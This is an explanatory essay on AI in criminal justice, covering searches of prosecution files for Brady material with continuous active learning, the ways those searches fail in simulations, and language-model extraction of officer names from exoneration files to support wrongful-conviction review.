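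Judges write their summary of the facts after deciding the case, so the summary can reveal the outcome. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (2026), a paper on using AI to predict legal decisions, includes a review step for records in which the court's reasoning has leaked into the facts or the wording reveals the label. That stops a model from taking the outcome from the text, but it doesn't correct rulings that were wrong. Rulings can also be out of date as evidence of current practice. People who win Brady claims wait ten years on average for relief, according to Garrett and colleagues, so a recent decision may describe how an office worked a decade ago.

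A better answer key would record a separate judgment on each question. Lawyers who know the file could mark whether the defence received an item and whether it was favourable, without being told how the court ruled. For materiality, Garrett and Gershowitz want judges to rely more on research into how jurors weigh evidence. Studies suggest, for example, that jurors trust informants less once they learn the informants had incentives to testify. That research could help correct a model that had learned to dismiss impeachment evidence, but it cannot establish what the jury in a particular trial would have done.

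### Flagging everything favourable

The alternative is to have the AI look for favourable items the defence did not receive and leave people to judge materiality. Justice Thurgood Marshall made the best argument for this four decades ago, in his dissent in *Bagley*.

Bagley's conviction for distributing Valium depended on two private security guards. Before the trial, the defence asked about any deals with witnesses and received sworn statements in which the guards denied that anyone had promised them a reward. But both had signed contracts under which a federal agency would pay them for information if it was satisfied with the results, and they signed the last of the sworn statements the day after the contracts. The trial judge later said disclosing the contracts would not have changed the verdict. The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back to an appeal court to apply the new materiality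 test.

Marshall objected that this test requires prosecutors to predict before a trial how much an item will matter, when they seldom know what the defence will be. At worst, Marshall wrote, it invites them "to gamble, to play the odds" that the evidence will not look decisive later. A withheld item may never come to light, and if it does, the prosecutor can still argue with hindsight that it was immaterial.

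Marshall also doubted that prosecutors could judge such evidence fairly, even when acting in good faith. In 1967 a federal prosecutor had asked a roomful of state prosecutors about a bank robbery in which several witnesses identified the suspect and one customer said he was not the robber. Only two said they would tell the defence about that customer. Marshall proposed that prosecutors disclose everything that might reasonably be considered favourable, a standard close to the one English law later adopted.

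The majority replied that if every omission, however trivial, counted as an error, prosecutors would face an impossible burden and no verdict would be secure. This is a serious point. Few people would want a new trial because the jury had not heard about one more charge against the Wisconsin witness with 20 convictions. Despite their criticisms, Garrett and Gershowitz do not think their data support abolishing the materiality test.

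Marshall also accepted that some omissions should not undo a verdict. His dissent proposed letting a conviction stand if the prosecution could prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the omission had made no difference. The concern about undoing verdicts has little force against an auditor that flags a document before trial, when the remedy is to send the defence a copy.

The burden on prosecutors is a stronger objection. Suppose a file contains 10,000 undisclosed documents, of which 40 are favourable. An auditor finds 36 of the 40 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,960. That makes about 235 flags, of which 15% are correct. A lawyer who spent five minutes on each flag could check them all in about 20 hours, compared with more than 800 hours for the whole file. But in a fraud case with four million documents, the same error rate would produce about 80,000 false flags, which would take one person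 more than three years of full-time work to check.

Prosecutors can avoid some of that work by ranking the flags, or by handing over harmless documents without arguing about them. Other documents need careful review because they might expose a witness to intimidation, and Marshall accepted exceptions for security and law enforcement needs. But if prosecutors also discard flags they consider immaterial, they are again gambling that the evidence they withhold won't turn out to be material, and using the machine's flags to choose which documents to gamble on.

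In Moss's case, a useful flag would show that page 44 is missing from the defence's list, conflicts with Hale's expected testimony, and records a request for a favour. It would not estimate the probability that the jury would have acquitted. Before trial, the prosecutor could send the page to Moss's lawyer the same day. After a conviction, a judge would have to weigh it alongside the fingerprint, the jacket and anything else the defence never received.

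## Searching the prosecution's files for evidence that helps the defence

The detective's note in Moss's case is easy to assess once someone has found it, but in a real investigation an auditor might have to find it among millions of pages. Most of the software that prosecutors use to search for documents was built for other jobs, such as tracking suspects or answering requests for documents in civil lawsuits.

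### Databases for building a case

*Big Data Prosecution and Brady* (Ferguson, 2020) describes an early version of the problem. Some American prosecutors, led by the Manhattan District Attorney's office, had adopted "intelligence-driven prosecution". They pooled data on active cases, uncharged crimes, places, "priority offenders" and criminal networks, then used it to target the people they thought were driving local crime. The systems could link suspects by time, place and association, but nobody had designed them to identify evidence that prosecutors must disclose.

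The same links could have helped the defence. A database that records gang rivalries, for example, might show that a witness belongs to a gang hostile to the accused. Ferguson proposed building disclosure into these systems, with a "Brady button" and flags for doubtful credibility, links between people and recurring patterns. Flags work well for facts that somebody has already recognised as important, such as a finding that an officer lied in court, but they are much less useful for material that nobody has read, such as the contents of a seized hard drive.

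Prosecutors use technology-assisted review to search their files for evidence that helps the defence, but they have very little guidance on how to use it for disclosure. According to Hartline and colleagues, a federal court first endorsed such software for civil cases in 2012, but the US Justice Department's manual for prosecutors still does not mention it. A 92-page survey of case law on these tools contains the word "criminal" once and never mentions "Brady".

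### How continuous active learning works

The usual method is continuous active learning (CAL), which *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (2015) described as apparently "the standard to beat". Hartline and colleagues explain it using four sets of documents. U is everything in the file. P is the incriminating documents, which strengthen the prosecution's case, and D is the exculpatory and impeachment documents, which help the defence. S is whatever the reviewers label as positive, meaning the kind of document they want the software to find. They can set S to P, to D, or to both together. The search then runs as follows:

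1. The reviewers choose a first batch of documents, either at random or with a keyword search.
2. They read the batch and label each document positive if it belongs in S and negative if it does not.
3. The software fits a classifier, a rule that separates the positive documents from the negative ones, to all the labels so far.
4. It uses the classifier to rank the unread documents by how likely they are to be positive.
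5. The reviewers read and label the documents at the top of the ranking, and the software repeats steps 3 and 4 with the new labels.
6. The reviewers stop after several batches in a row contain no new positives.

To fit a classifier, the software represents each document as a point, so that documents with similar features lie close together. The simplest kind, a linear classifier, draws a straight line between the positive and negative points. The further an unread document lies on the positive side of the line, the higher it ranks.

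Many machine-learning systems give people borderline cases to label, because those labels improve the classifier most. CAL instead gives reviewers the documents most likely to be positive, since the reviewers will have to read all of those anyway and want to read as few others as possible. This saves a great deal of time, but documents unlike anything in S end up at the bottom of the ranking, and the reviewers may stop before they reach them.

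Incriminating documents often resemble one another. Emails about a conspiracy may use the same code word, fall within the same few weeks and pass between the same people. An alibi, a lead to another suspect and a witness's grudge against the accused may have nothing in common with those emails or with each other.

### A search of 10,000 documents

Suppose a file contains 10,000 documents, of which 300 are incriminating and six are favourable to the defence. The reviewers start with 100 documents chosen at random. On average, this batch will contain three of the incriminating documents. Each favourable document has a 99% chance of being left out, so the chance that the batch contains at least one of the six is about

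1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06, or 6%.

The chance of at least one incriminating document is about 95%, so in most searches the reviewers begin with a few incriminating documents to label and no favourable ones. The software ranks similar documents highest, so the next batch contains more incriminating documents. Eventually the reviewers have found nearly all 300, new batches stop producing positives, and the search ends. The six favourable documents are left out without anyone having seen them or decided to withhold them.

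The overall result could still look excellent. If the reviewers had meant to find both kinds of document, and found all 300 of one kind but none of the 6 favourable ones, their overall recall would be 300 out of 306, or 98%, even though their recall for the favourable documents would be zero. An auditor therefore has to measure recall separately for each kind.

With a bigger random batch, the reviewers would have to read about 1,100 documents for an even chance of finding at least one of the six, and about 3,900 for a 95% chance. Choosing the first batch deliberately would take much less reading. In Moss's case, a search for every document that mentions Hale would put page 44 of the notebook in the first batch, if somebody had transcribed the detective's handwriting.

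### Simulating the ways a search can fail

Hartline and colleagues tested CAL on four invented collections, each containing 1,600 documents, 500 of them incriminating. Three collections also had 100 favourable and 1,000 irrelevant documents, and the fourth had ten favourable and 1,090 irrelevant ones. Each document was a point on a plane, and the points clustered around a few centres. They ran 11 simulations, S1 to S11, to test four risks. In every simulation except S1, the reviewers labelled both P and D as positive, either in one combined search or in two separate ones.

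| Risk | Simulation | Type of search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers don't label D as positive | S1 | Combined, with only P positive | Misses D |
| | S2 | Combined, with P and D positive | Finds both, D more slowly |
| D is rare | S3 | Combined | Misses D completely |
| | S4 | Separate | Finds D once a first example turns up |
| One line can't separate both P and D from the rest | S5 | Combined | Misses most of D, or requires a lot of irrelevant reading |
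| | S6 | Combined, multicalibrated | Finds both, with a lot of irrelevant reading |
| | S7 | Separate | Finds both about equally well |
| | S10 | Combined, support vector machine | Finds both, D more slowly |
| D is too varied for one line | S8 | Separate | Misses some of D unless reviewers read many irrelevant documents |
| | S9 | Combined, multicalibrated | Finds D, but progress stalls partway |
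| | S11 | Combined, support vector machine | Finds both, D more slowly |

S1 and S2 used the easiest collection, in which one straight line could separate all the useful documents from the irrelevant ones. They differed only in whether the reviewers labelled favourable documents as positive, and without those labels the search missed the documents. A prosecutor could leave the labels out on purpose, but could also easily do so by mistake. For example, someone who doesn't know that the accused will claim an alibi may mark an email supporting it as irrelevant. Hartline and colleagues cite Jennifer Mason McAward's study of 386 Brady rulings, which found that 42% of violations were unintentional.

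When favourable documents were rare, labelling them correctly made no difference in a combined search, because the first batch contained none to label. S4 did better because it searched for favourable documents separately and treated incriminating ones as negative examples, so they could not dominate the ranking. Once random selection turned up one favourable document, this search quickly found the others.

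But even a separate search needs that first example. In the file of 10,000 documents, ten random batches of 100 would miss all six favourable ones about 53% of the time. A team that stopped after several empty batches would conclude that there was nothing to find. The team would need either a targeted first batch or a rule against stopping before it finds a favourable document.

In S5, the irrelevant documents lay between the incriminating documents (P) and those favourable to the defence (D). One line could separate most of P from the irrelevant documents, and another could separate most of D from them, but any line with P and D on the same side also had many irrelevant documents there. The reviewers could either stop when they had found the incriminating documents, and miss most of the favourable ones, or keep reading through a large amount of irrelevant material.

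The last risk is that favourable documents are too different from one another. In S8, they formed three clusters on different sides of the irrelevant documents, as an alibi, a secret deal and another suspect's confession might in a real file. A separate search for D no longer solved the problem, because no single line could separate all three clusters from the rest.

### Two searches or a more flexible classifier

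Hartline and colleagues recommend that prosecutors run the software once for incriminating evidence and once for Brady material. When a line could separate the favourable documents from the rest, running it twice did not significantly increase the amount of irrelevant reading. The main extra work is another initial batch, a second set of labels and a second decision about when to stop. One reviewer can supply both sets of labels by marking each document as incriminating, favourable or neither.

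Each search should also have its own share of the reviewers' time. To compare results on one graph, the researchers used a version that switched between the searches. Both started with equal weight, and whenever one suggested an irrelevant document, the software reduced that search's weight and chose from it less often. This works well for finding as many useful documents as possible of either kind. But if each failure cut the weight by 10%, and the search for favourable documents began with 20 failures while the other kept succeeding, the search for favourable documents would soon receive only about 11% of the reviewers' attention. An office that needs to find six documents among 10,000 should expect a long run of failures and keep searching.

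The alternative is multicalibration, which combines several lines in a single search. Predictions are calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the documents given a 30% chance of being positive are positive. Multicalibrated predictions are also accurate, within a set tolerance, for many smaller groups of documents. The algorithm starts with all the documents in one group. If it finds a line that divides the group into parts with clearly different shares of positive documents, it splits the group there, then tries to split the new groups the same way. When there are too many groups, it merges those with similar shares. The reviewers read from the group with the highest share of positives, so they can find several clusters that no single line would capture.

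Hartline and colleagues also prove a limit on the algorithm's errors. Suppose the positive documents form k clusters, and a straight line can separate each cluster from the irrelevant documents. If the tolerance is

α = 4ε(1 − ε) / k,

then giving every document the majority label of its group will mislabel at most a fraction ε of the documents that the reviewers have already labelled. More clusters require a smaller tolerance, and therefore finer groups.

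This guarantee is weak when favourable documents are rare. With 1,000 labelled documents and ε set at 1%, the algorithm could make ten errors, enough to misclassify all six favourable documents. If the reviewers have not labelled any of the six, the guarantee doesn't cover them.

Multicalibration also required more irrelevant reading in S6 and S9. In S9, the discovery of favourable documents stalled while the incriminating ones came in, so reviewers might have stopped too early. Running a multicalibrated search separately for each kind of document removed the stall. (For S6, the article's text reports that the search found the favourable documents first, but the caption under the graph gives the opposite order.)

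A support vector machine, a common type of classifier, avoided most of the extra reading. It maps the points into more dimensions, where a flat boundary can sometimes separate groups that a line on the original plane cannot. The method worked in S10 and S11, though the favourable documents still turned up more slowly than the incriminating ones. Whether it would work on a real case file depends on the documents.

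### From simulations to real case files

The simulations used no real evidence and no commercial software. Hartline and colleagues chose simple data so they could see why each search failed. They argue that the results apply more widely because any classifier either can or can't separate the documents in a file. That is a good reason to believe these failures can happen, but it isn't evidence of how often they do, and the researchers don't estimate this.

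Better classifiers may solve the problems in S5 and S8. The risks from missing labels and rare documents are more likely to persist, because even a very good classifier can't learn from examples it hasn't been given. Running two separate searches is an easy precaution against both risks, and worth adopting without waiting for a study of real cases.

Large language models might help find rare documents, because a lawyer can describe the evidence instead of waiting for an example to turn up. The law firm Redgrave tested this approach on 45,004 documents from the opioid industry. Relativity, a document-review software company, supplied a generative AI tool that labelled each document according to written instructions, and an older tool based on active learning. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 that were relevant. Measured against the expert's labels, the generative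 tool had 88% recall and 29% precision, and the older tool had 64% recall and 39% precision.

*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) argues that the comparison was unfair. Contract lawyers had filtered the older tool's results but not the generative tool's, and they had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant. With the lawyers' filter applied to both, recall was 64% for the older tool and 59.5% for the generative tool. Without the filter, recall was 97.2% and 88%. Achieving 97.2% with the older tool would have been very expensive in practice, but a variant of CAL trained on only 2,000 labelled documents performed about as well as the generative tool.

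Cormack and Grossman helped to develop CAL, so they have a stake in the result, and 73 relevant documents is a small sample. The test was also much easier than a search for Brady material. About 7% of the documents were relevant, compared with 0.06% in the example of six favourable documents among 10,000. The reviewers were also looking for documents relevant to a civil-style request, and did not have to work out how a defence lawyer might use them.

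Results from one kind of legal search may not carry over to another. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders*, Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a tool with New Jersey's public defenders, publicly funded lawyers for people who cannot afford their own. The tool searches the office's past briefs, not evidence. Search models became worse at answering the defenders' real queries when trained on existing legal datasets, but improved when trained on material designed for this work.

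As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of how well language models find evidence that helps the defence in real criminal case files. The nearest substitute is *Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026), which tested models on simulated investigation records from Allentown, Pennsylvania. Most models could not do the work and named suspects whom the records did not support. A few of the strongest could match a person across different companies' records, reconstruct the person's day, detect a false witness account and decline to answer when there was too little evidence.

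Even these models sometimes accepted a caller's story that the records contradicted. They also treated people near an incident as participants, and a criminal record or firearm licence as a sign of involvement. These errors are especially worrying in a search for favourable evidence, because a model that assumes the caller is right could overlook the record that shows the caller is wrong.

Some prosecutors already use AI without waiting for such tests. KSL's *Salt Lake County prosecutors using AI to review evidence* reports that the Utah county's district attorney, Sim Gill, says humans remain in control of the process. People also assign every label in CAL, but the software selects which documents they see.

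### Evidence that nobody noticed

Courts have not settled whether it counts as suppression when prosecutors search poorly, miss a favourable document and so never give it to the defence. The question arises because the duty in *Kyles* covers evidence "known" to others acting for the government, and a file on a hard drive may be known to nobody.

Hartline and colleagues argue for strict liability, meaning liability regardless of knowledge, partly from cases in which prosecutors gave the defence an entire file without searching it. Most courts that have considered the question accept this as disclosure, even if the prosecutors did not know what the file contained. The argument is that if handing over an unread document counts as disclosing it, keeping it back should count as suppressing it. Courts could also read these cases more narrowly, as deciding only that prosecutors need not search everything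 they hold.

Strict liability would also be more practical than having judges order prosecutors to use particular search settings, because those orders would soon become obsolete as the technology changed. It would leave the choice of method to prosecutors and give them a reason to choose a good one. Even a careful search will miss some documents. Hartline and colleagues would still hold the prosecution responsible for these, because it may be the only party that could have found them and because placing the risk on the prosecution does not lead to innocent people being convicted.

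The main legal obstacle is *Arizona v. Youngblood*, in which police negligently failed to preserve or test stains on a victim's clothing. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that losing potentially useful evidence does not violate due process unless the police acted in bad faith. A court could treat an unread email in the same way, as evidence that was only potentially favourable. The comparison isn't very convincing, though, because the email can still be read, while nobody can know what a test on a lost stain would have shown.

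Courts could instead weigh the burden of a search against its likely benefit. Before *Kyles*, a federal appeal court in Washington suggested that the more work a search required, the more likely it had to be to find something before prosecutors were obliged to do it. Prosecutors would therefore have to search more as software made searching easier. This approach would be fairer to a small office with an enormous file, but prosecutors would find it harder to predict what a court would later expect of them.

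Strict liability could also encourage prosecutors to collect less evidence. Chen warns that they may decline to use lawful warrants and subpoenas because they don't want to hold data they cannot review, and then neither side gets the evidence.

The rule might also do little to deter careless searches. A court can act only if somebody later finds the missing document, which Hartline and colleagues acknowledge will be rare, and the accused would still have to show that the document was material. Chen prefers to have trial judges order reasonable search steps in advance, using their existing powers over the exchange of evidence. The two proposals are compatible, but Chen's can work before anyone goes to prison.

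An auditor could help enforce either of them. Hartline and colleagues suggest that prosecutors might have to disclose how they used the software, including whether they ran a separate search for Brady material and whether they labelled such material as positive. A judge could check both from the search records without knowing what the search had missed.

### Data outside the warrant

A second legal problem arises when police seize more data than they are allowed to search. In November 2003, US Army investigators obtained a warrant to seize hard drives from an accounting firm, Taxes International, while investigating one of its clients. They copied the drives in full, including the files of many clients who were not under suspicion. By about December 2004, they had separated the files covered by the warrant from the rest.

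The Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, prevents the government from searching the remaining files without a new warrant. But the government still physically holds those files, and they may contain evidence that would help the accused. It could violate the Fourth Amendment by searching for that evidence, or due process by failing to disclose it.

Hartline and colleagues describe three possible solutions. Courts could decide that the disclosure duty does not cover files outside the warrant, because the government does not lawfully possess them. They could apply the duty to everything seized, which might require prosecutors to search all of it. Or they could adopt an "encounter rule", under which investigators must disclose any favourable evidence they come across while separating the files but may not go back to look for more.

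The encounter rule might achieve little, as S1 shows. If investigators label only incriminating documents as positive, the software will steer them away from favourable ones, and they will encounter very few. Hartline and colleagues therefore argue that courts should at least let investigators label any favourable document they encounter as positive, even if it falls outside the warrant. A multicalibrated classifier would also be most useful under the encounter rule, because investigators could not run a second search.

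However, a positive label makes the software look for similar documents. If investigators found a favourable email in another client's file and labelled it, the software might soon lead them to more of that client's private correspondence. This is less intrusive than a full search of the remaining files, but the difference is smaller than the word "encounter" implies. Courts would probably need to limit what investigators may do with anything incriminating they happen to find.

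Some judges already attach conditions to digital warrants, such as time limits or restrictions on the software that investigators may use. Conditions that allow a search only for incriminating evidence may protect other people's privacy but harm the accused's defence.

### When the defence does the searching

Defence lawyers who receive the whole file have the clear advantage of knowing what the defence will be when they search it. A lawyer who plans to argue mistaken identity can label documents about the eyewitness correctly from the first batch, while a prosecutor may have to guess.

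Prosecution files can be overwhelmingly large. The file in Jeffrey Skilling's case ran to several hundred million pages. Unless prosecutors have acted in bad faith, courts generally don't require them to organise such a file or point out the parts that help the defence. One appeal court ruled that prosecutors did not have to transcribe 65 hours of recorded conversations, because the defence had the tapes and 13 months to listen to them. Chen reports that some trial judges do require prosecutors to identify any favourable evidence they know about. One such judge, in a case with more than four million pages, would not accept a searchable, indexed database as a substitute. But this requirement doesn't help the defence find evidence that the prosecutors haven't noticed either.

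Reading too little of the file usually hurts the defence more than the prosecution. Prosecutors who miss one incriminating email may have many others, but Chen points out that exculpatory evidence is seldom duplicated.

Courts have allowed prosecutors to hand over files without searching them, partly because the courts assume both sides can search equally well. Hartline and colleagues suggest that if prosecutors have better software than the defence, courts might make them do more of the searching. Good tools for the defence would make it easier to justify leaving the work to defence lawyers.

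For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people with experience of public defence in the United States, and 16 were eager to use AI to make sense of the evidence they receive. One had a case with more than 100,000 records, many of them duplicates. Another described receiving 12 hours of video, about ten of which had nothing to do with the crime. The most common requests were for transcripts and summaries, and several people wanted software that could find a particular moment in a recording, such as when an officer reads a suspect their rights.

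Three of the 17 said they already used commercial AI tools for this work. They checked the results against the original recordings, and one said jumping to the right point in a video had saved two hours. The sample is small and includes six law professors, so it can't show how common such tools are among public defenders.

Money is one obstacle. Public offices need approval to buy software, and private lawyers who take on public defence work may not be able to afford even a standard legal database. Confidentiality is another, because many AI services process documents on outside servers. Some lawyers would only use a closed system that kept clients' information inside the office.

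Prosecutors can also prevent the defence from using AI. Two of the people Cheong and colleagues interviewed said prosecutors gave them unredacted sensitive material, such as bank records or warrants that named informants, only if they agreed not to submit it to AI systems. These agreements, known as protective orders, ruled out even automatic transcription. There are good reasons to protect an informant's name, but a blanket ban applies equally to a public chatbot and a program running on the defence office's own computer.

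New Jersey's public defenders tried NotebookLM, a Google product that answers questions from documents a user supplies, before they settled on a search tool for past briefs. Experienced defenders submitted 100 legal queries, and Stammbach and colleagues report that 66% of the answers had problems, including invented citations and wrong references to the source documents. The test didn't measure how well such a tool would search evidence, because the queries were about law. But the result is a good reason for lawyers to prefer software that links to the original page or recording over software that only describes it.

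Prosecutors and defence lawyers are now turning to these tools, including in smaller cases. In work presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Turner on AI Discovery in Criminal Cases* (2026), the law professor Jenia Iontcheva Turner writes that gigabytes of video, audio and text now accompany "even run-of-the-mill criminal cases". A public defender with hundreds of clients may have only a few hours for each, not enough to watch the 12 hours of video in one of those cases.

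## Screening closed cases for signs of a wrongful conviction

After a conviction, the defence lawyer moves on to other clients and the file goes into storage, where it usually stays unless the prisoner persuades somebody to open it. The teams that review closed cases are very small. *How AI Could Help Wrongful Conviction Review Cases* (Ikeh, 2025) reports that the Los Angeles district attorney's conviction review unit had received 2,262 requests by January 2024 and denied 1,743 of them. The unit has exonerated sixteen people since 2015. An agent at a Michigan unit with more than 1,600 requests told WKAR (2022) that only two agents investigated cases and that they could handle two or three at a time.

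An AI could help sort these requests or search the files of people who have never sent one. The best-documented attempt to build such a system comes from New Orleans.

### From boxes of paper to a list of officers

Innocence Project New Orleans works to overturn wrongful convictions in Louisiana. With the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit, it set out to index every police officer, prosecutor and laboratory worker named in more than 300,000 pages of exoneration files, and to record what each of them did. Ibrahim, Dao and Shah (2024), in *Innocence Discovery Lab*, describe the process:

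1. Staff scan the papers, and software turns the images into text and gives each document an identifier and a case number.
2. An image classifier looks at a thumbnail of each page and picks out police reports and court transcripts. File names are often wrong, and a single file can contain over a thousand pages of different documents.
3. A program cuts each document into overlapping passages of 500 words. It converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
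4. A language model writes an imaginary answer to a question about which officers appear in the document. The program then retrieves the 20 real passages closest to that answer. The imaginary answer may be factually wrong, but it resembles the passages the program is looking for.
5. A language model reads the 20 passages and lists each officer's name, role and the context in which the name appears.
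6. A program merges different mentions of the same officer and matches the officer to misconduct records.

The sixth step was still a plan when the paper appeared. Most of the testing concerned the fifth.

As a baseline, the researchers wrote a simple search pattern that looked for a title, such as "Detective", followed by a name. In a sentence saying that John Ruiz took part in a joint investigation with Detective Martin Sholtz, the pattern finds Sholtz but misses Ruiz, who is named without a title. On police reports it found only about half the officers.

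GPT-4 did much better. With the best settings, it found 105 of 125 names in five police reports and added only two wrong ones. In four court transcripts it found 34 of 37 but added 27 wrong ones. The researchers chose the settings with an F-beta score, which here gives recall twice the importance of precision:

F = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall).

GPT-4 scored 0.86 on the reports and 0.81 on the transcripts. The tests were small, with three to nine files per setting, so some settings may have scored better because their files were easier. The answers also changed from run to run. Combining the names from several runs improved the results, though the gains were small after the fourth run.

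*Improving LLM-driven information extraction* (Ibrahim and Passmore, October 2024) reports a second test, using newer models on 19 documents. Giving a model one page at a time worked far better than giving it the whole document.

| Method | Documents | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title-and-name pattern | Police reports | 52% | 85% |
| Title-and-name pattern | Court transcripts | 43% | 87% |
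| GPT-4, retrieved passages | Police reports | 84% | 98% |
| GPT-4, retrieved passages | Court transcripts | 92% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, page by page | Both | 93% | 49% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, page by page | Both | 91% | 29% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, page by page | Both | 76% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whole document | Both | 48% | 82% |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. The open Mixtral model scored lower, but an office can run it on its own computers without sending confidential files to anyone.

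The low precision matters less than it seems, because the model has to give each person's role. For example, it listed Thomas Burns but described him as a victim's father, not an officer. This counts as an error in the scores, but a program could easily remove it. The answer key is a bigger concern because, according to HRDAG's account of the second test, search patterns identified the correct names. If those patterns also missed people like Ruiz, the models' true recall could be lower than the figure in the table.

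Claude 3 Haiku found 16 of the 17 officers in a 227-page transcript for $0.12. A person would have taken about five hours and cost about $150. At those rates, processing the full 300,000 pages would cost about $160 by machine and about $200,000 by hand, not including the cost of checking the results.

Simple search patterns sometimes work as well as a language model. *What Are the Facts?* (Bendová, Knap et al., 2025) extracted descriptions of crimes from Slovak court verdicts. A language model and a carefully written set of search patterns each matched human annotators in about 90% of cases. The patterns could rely on the typical words and spacing that introduce these descriptions in Slovak verdicts, but American police files are much less uniform.

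### Bad handwriting and similar names

HRDAG (2024) examined two documents from the second test to see why the results varied so much. One was a blurry, slanted 185-page court exhibit, in which the four models found between 28 and 31 of 32 officers. The other was a five-page police report from 1988, written in neat cursive. A person could read it easily, but the models found only three to five of its 11 officers.

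Much of the trouble began before the report reached the language models. Several officers' names appeared only in a box marked "Other Officers" on the first page. The text-recognition software read the boxes on that page in the wrong order and mixed their contents, so the names ended up next to a phrase about a doctor in the emergency room, with nothing to show they belonged to police officers.

Misread names also make it harder to link records. In the exhibit, the software turned "Lynn Anderson" into "Ypas Anderson". A program can allow for such mistakes by accepting similar names as matches. The second test accepted any pair that scored above 80% on Jaro-Winkler similarity, a standard measure. The two Anderson names score about 81%. But the exhibit also lists two crime laboratory photographers, James Dupuis and James Ducos, whose names score about 91%. Any cutoff low enough to match the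 Anderson names would therefore also treat the two photographers as one person.

Ibrahim and colleagues planned a program that would first group mentions that seem to refer to the same officer, using the name, role, context, date and jurisdiction in each mention. "Detective Jones" could be any of several officers, but a nearby reference to "Detective Tom Jones of the New Orleans PD" might show which one. Comparing every pair of mentions would take too long, since 100,000 mentions make about five billion pairs. The program would therefore compare only mentions that have something in common, such as part of a name.

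A mistaken link could attach one officer's misconduct to another, so a person should check the original documents before anyone relies on it.

### What linking cases adds

In the invented case of Moss, the file shows that a passer-by picked him out of a set of photographs, which is not suspicious in itself. But suppose the detective who obtained that identification did the same in 20 convictions, four of which are now in serious doubt. A reviewer who saw only Moss's file would not know this.

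A detective with four doubtful convictions might just have had bad luck. If 2% of all convictions in the city are doubtful, a detective with 200 convictions would have four doubtful ones on average. A detective with 20 convictions would average 0.4, and the probability of having four or more by chance would be about one in 1,700. But in a city with 500 such detectives, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least one had a record this bad by luck alone.

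An auditor therefore needs to know how many ordinary cases each detective worked on, which exoneration files cannot show. A high count can also push itself higher, because once a detective is notorious, lawyers look harder at that detective's other cases and find more problems than they would in a colleague's.

A detective's record can help free someone who was wrongly convicted. George Calicut spent more than 25 years in prison for a 1999 murder in Detroit. Michigan Public's *Detroit man whose confession to 1999 murder was coerced by rogue cop* (2026) reports that he left prison in March 2026 after prosecutors acknowledged that a police officer had coerced his confession. According to Michigan Law, whose students worked on the case for nearly six years, the new evidence was DNA tests and the detective's well-documented history of obtaining false statements. Calicut's 1999 file could not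 have contained all of that history.

Innocence Project New Orleans built the other dataset needed for such a link in 2022, a public database of police misconduct. It covers more than 40,000 allegations from 194 agencies, according to HRDAG's *How Structuring Data Unburies Critical Louisiana Police Misconduct Data* (2025). Collecting the records was slow because most existed only on paper. HRDAG's *Quantifying Police Misconduct in Louisiana* (2023) describes Ibrahim making long drives with a portable scanner.

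By February 2025, the team had prepared the exoneration files for merging with the database. It planned to point caseworkers to other convictions involving the same officers, and to those officers' partners, supervisors and trainees. This is a reasonable way to choose which files to read first, but having trained under a dishonest detective is very weak evidence against anyone.

Ibrahim later joined a larger project in California, the Police Records Access Project, according to MetroConnections' speaker profile *Ayyub Ibrahim*. In August 2025, the project published about 1.5 million pages on police violence and misconduct. HRDAG's *How LLMs Made the Police Records Access Project Possible* (2025) explains that the records arrived disconnected, and that the team used language models, with human supervision throughout, to extract key facts for grouping documents about the same incident.

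The project also checks whether police agencies are following the disclosure law. Its software compares the records the project has received with the incidents that agencies report to the state, and staff ask about any incidents with no matching records. Current's *How AI-assisted workflows are unlocking California police records* reports that this identified thousands of cases that agencies might not otherwise have sent. Staff review every case that the software flags as misconduct. The law covers only serious force and certain kinds of confirmed misconduct, so an officer who isn't in the database doesn't necessarily have a clean record.

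Defence lawyers already use the *Police Records Access Project*. One learned from it that a sheriff's deputy had taken part in an earlier beating that led to a large civil settlement, according to the Online Journalism Awards.

### Tools in use and tools on paper

The California Innocence Project began using CoCounsel, an AI legal assistant built on GPT-4, in 2023. Michael Semanchik, then the group's managing attorney, tested it before its public release. With only ten full-time staff, the group screened 800 to 1,000 cases a year, investigated about 150 and litigated up to 60.

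ABA Journal's *California Innocence Project harnesses generative AI for work to free wrongfully convicted* reports that Semanchik loaded a limited number of documents from several ongoing cases into CoCounsel, which helped to identify inconsistencies in witnesses' statements and testimony. It also helped with legal research, emails and memos. Semanchik hoped it would eventually read whole files at intake and send the strongest cases to a lawyer, but said it could not yet do that. The article gives no figures for how many inconsistencies CoCounsel found or missed.

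The Machine-Assisted Review Tool for Honest Assessments, or MARTHA, was still a concept in May 2025. Ikeh, a former law clerk at the Los Angeles unit, proposed it to help with the backlog there. It would convert request forms to text, summarise transcripts and court opinions, flag contradictions in testimony and disputed forensic evidence, and cite the passage behind each conclusion. It would also draft denial letters for claims it rated as weak, but a prosecutor would make the final decision.

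The denial letters are the riskiest part of this plan. A prosecutor with hundreds of requests to answer may find it much easier to sign a finished letter than to open the file and look for a reason not to sign. MARTHA could instead give the prosecutor the best argument for reopening each case, even the weak ones. This would take longer, but spending an unnecessary hour reading a file is far less serious than wrongly denying a prisoner's request.

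Justice Audit has a simpler task, which is to compare prison sentences with the legal limits. In *We Built an AI System to Find Unlawful Prison Sentences*, its developer, Noah Aron, says it has already helped to free several people in Alabama. One of them, Casey, was serving 18 years for an offence with a maximum of ten. Aron credits the system with finding her, but also says that his brother, a public defender, found her while reviewing cases by hand, so the software's role is unclear. These cases are corrections of sentencing errors, not exonerations. The software can find such errors relatively easily because the prison's data includes both the offence and the sentence.

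Another tool, Redo.io, prepares statistical reports for challenges under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people contest a conviction or sentence by showing racial disparity across similar cases. According to *MERCI Cards* (2026), ordinary code calculates the statistics, a language model explains them, and a lawyer must review every report before filing it.

### Has AI review led to an exoneration?

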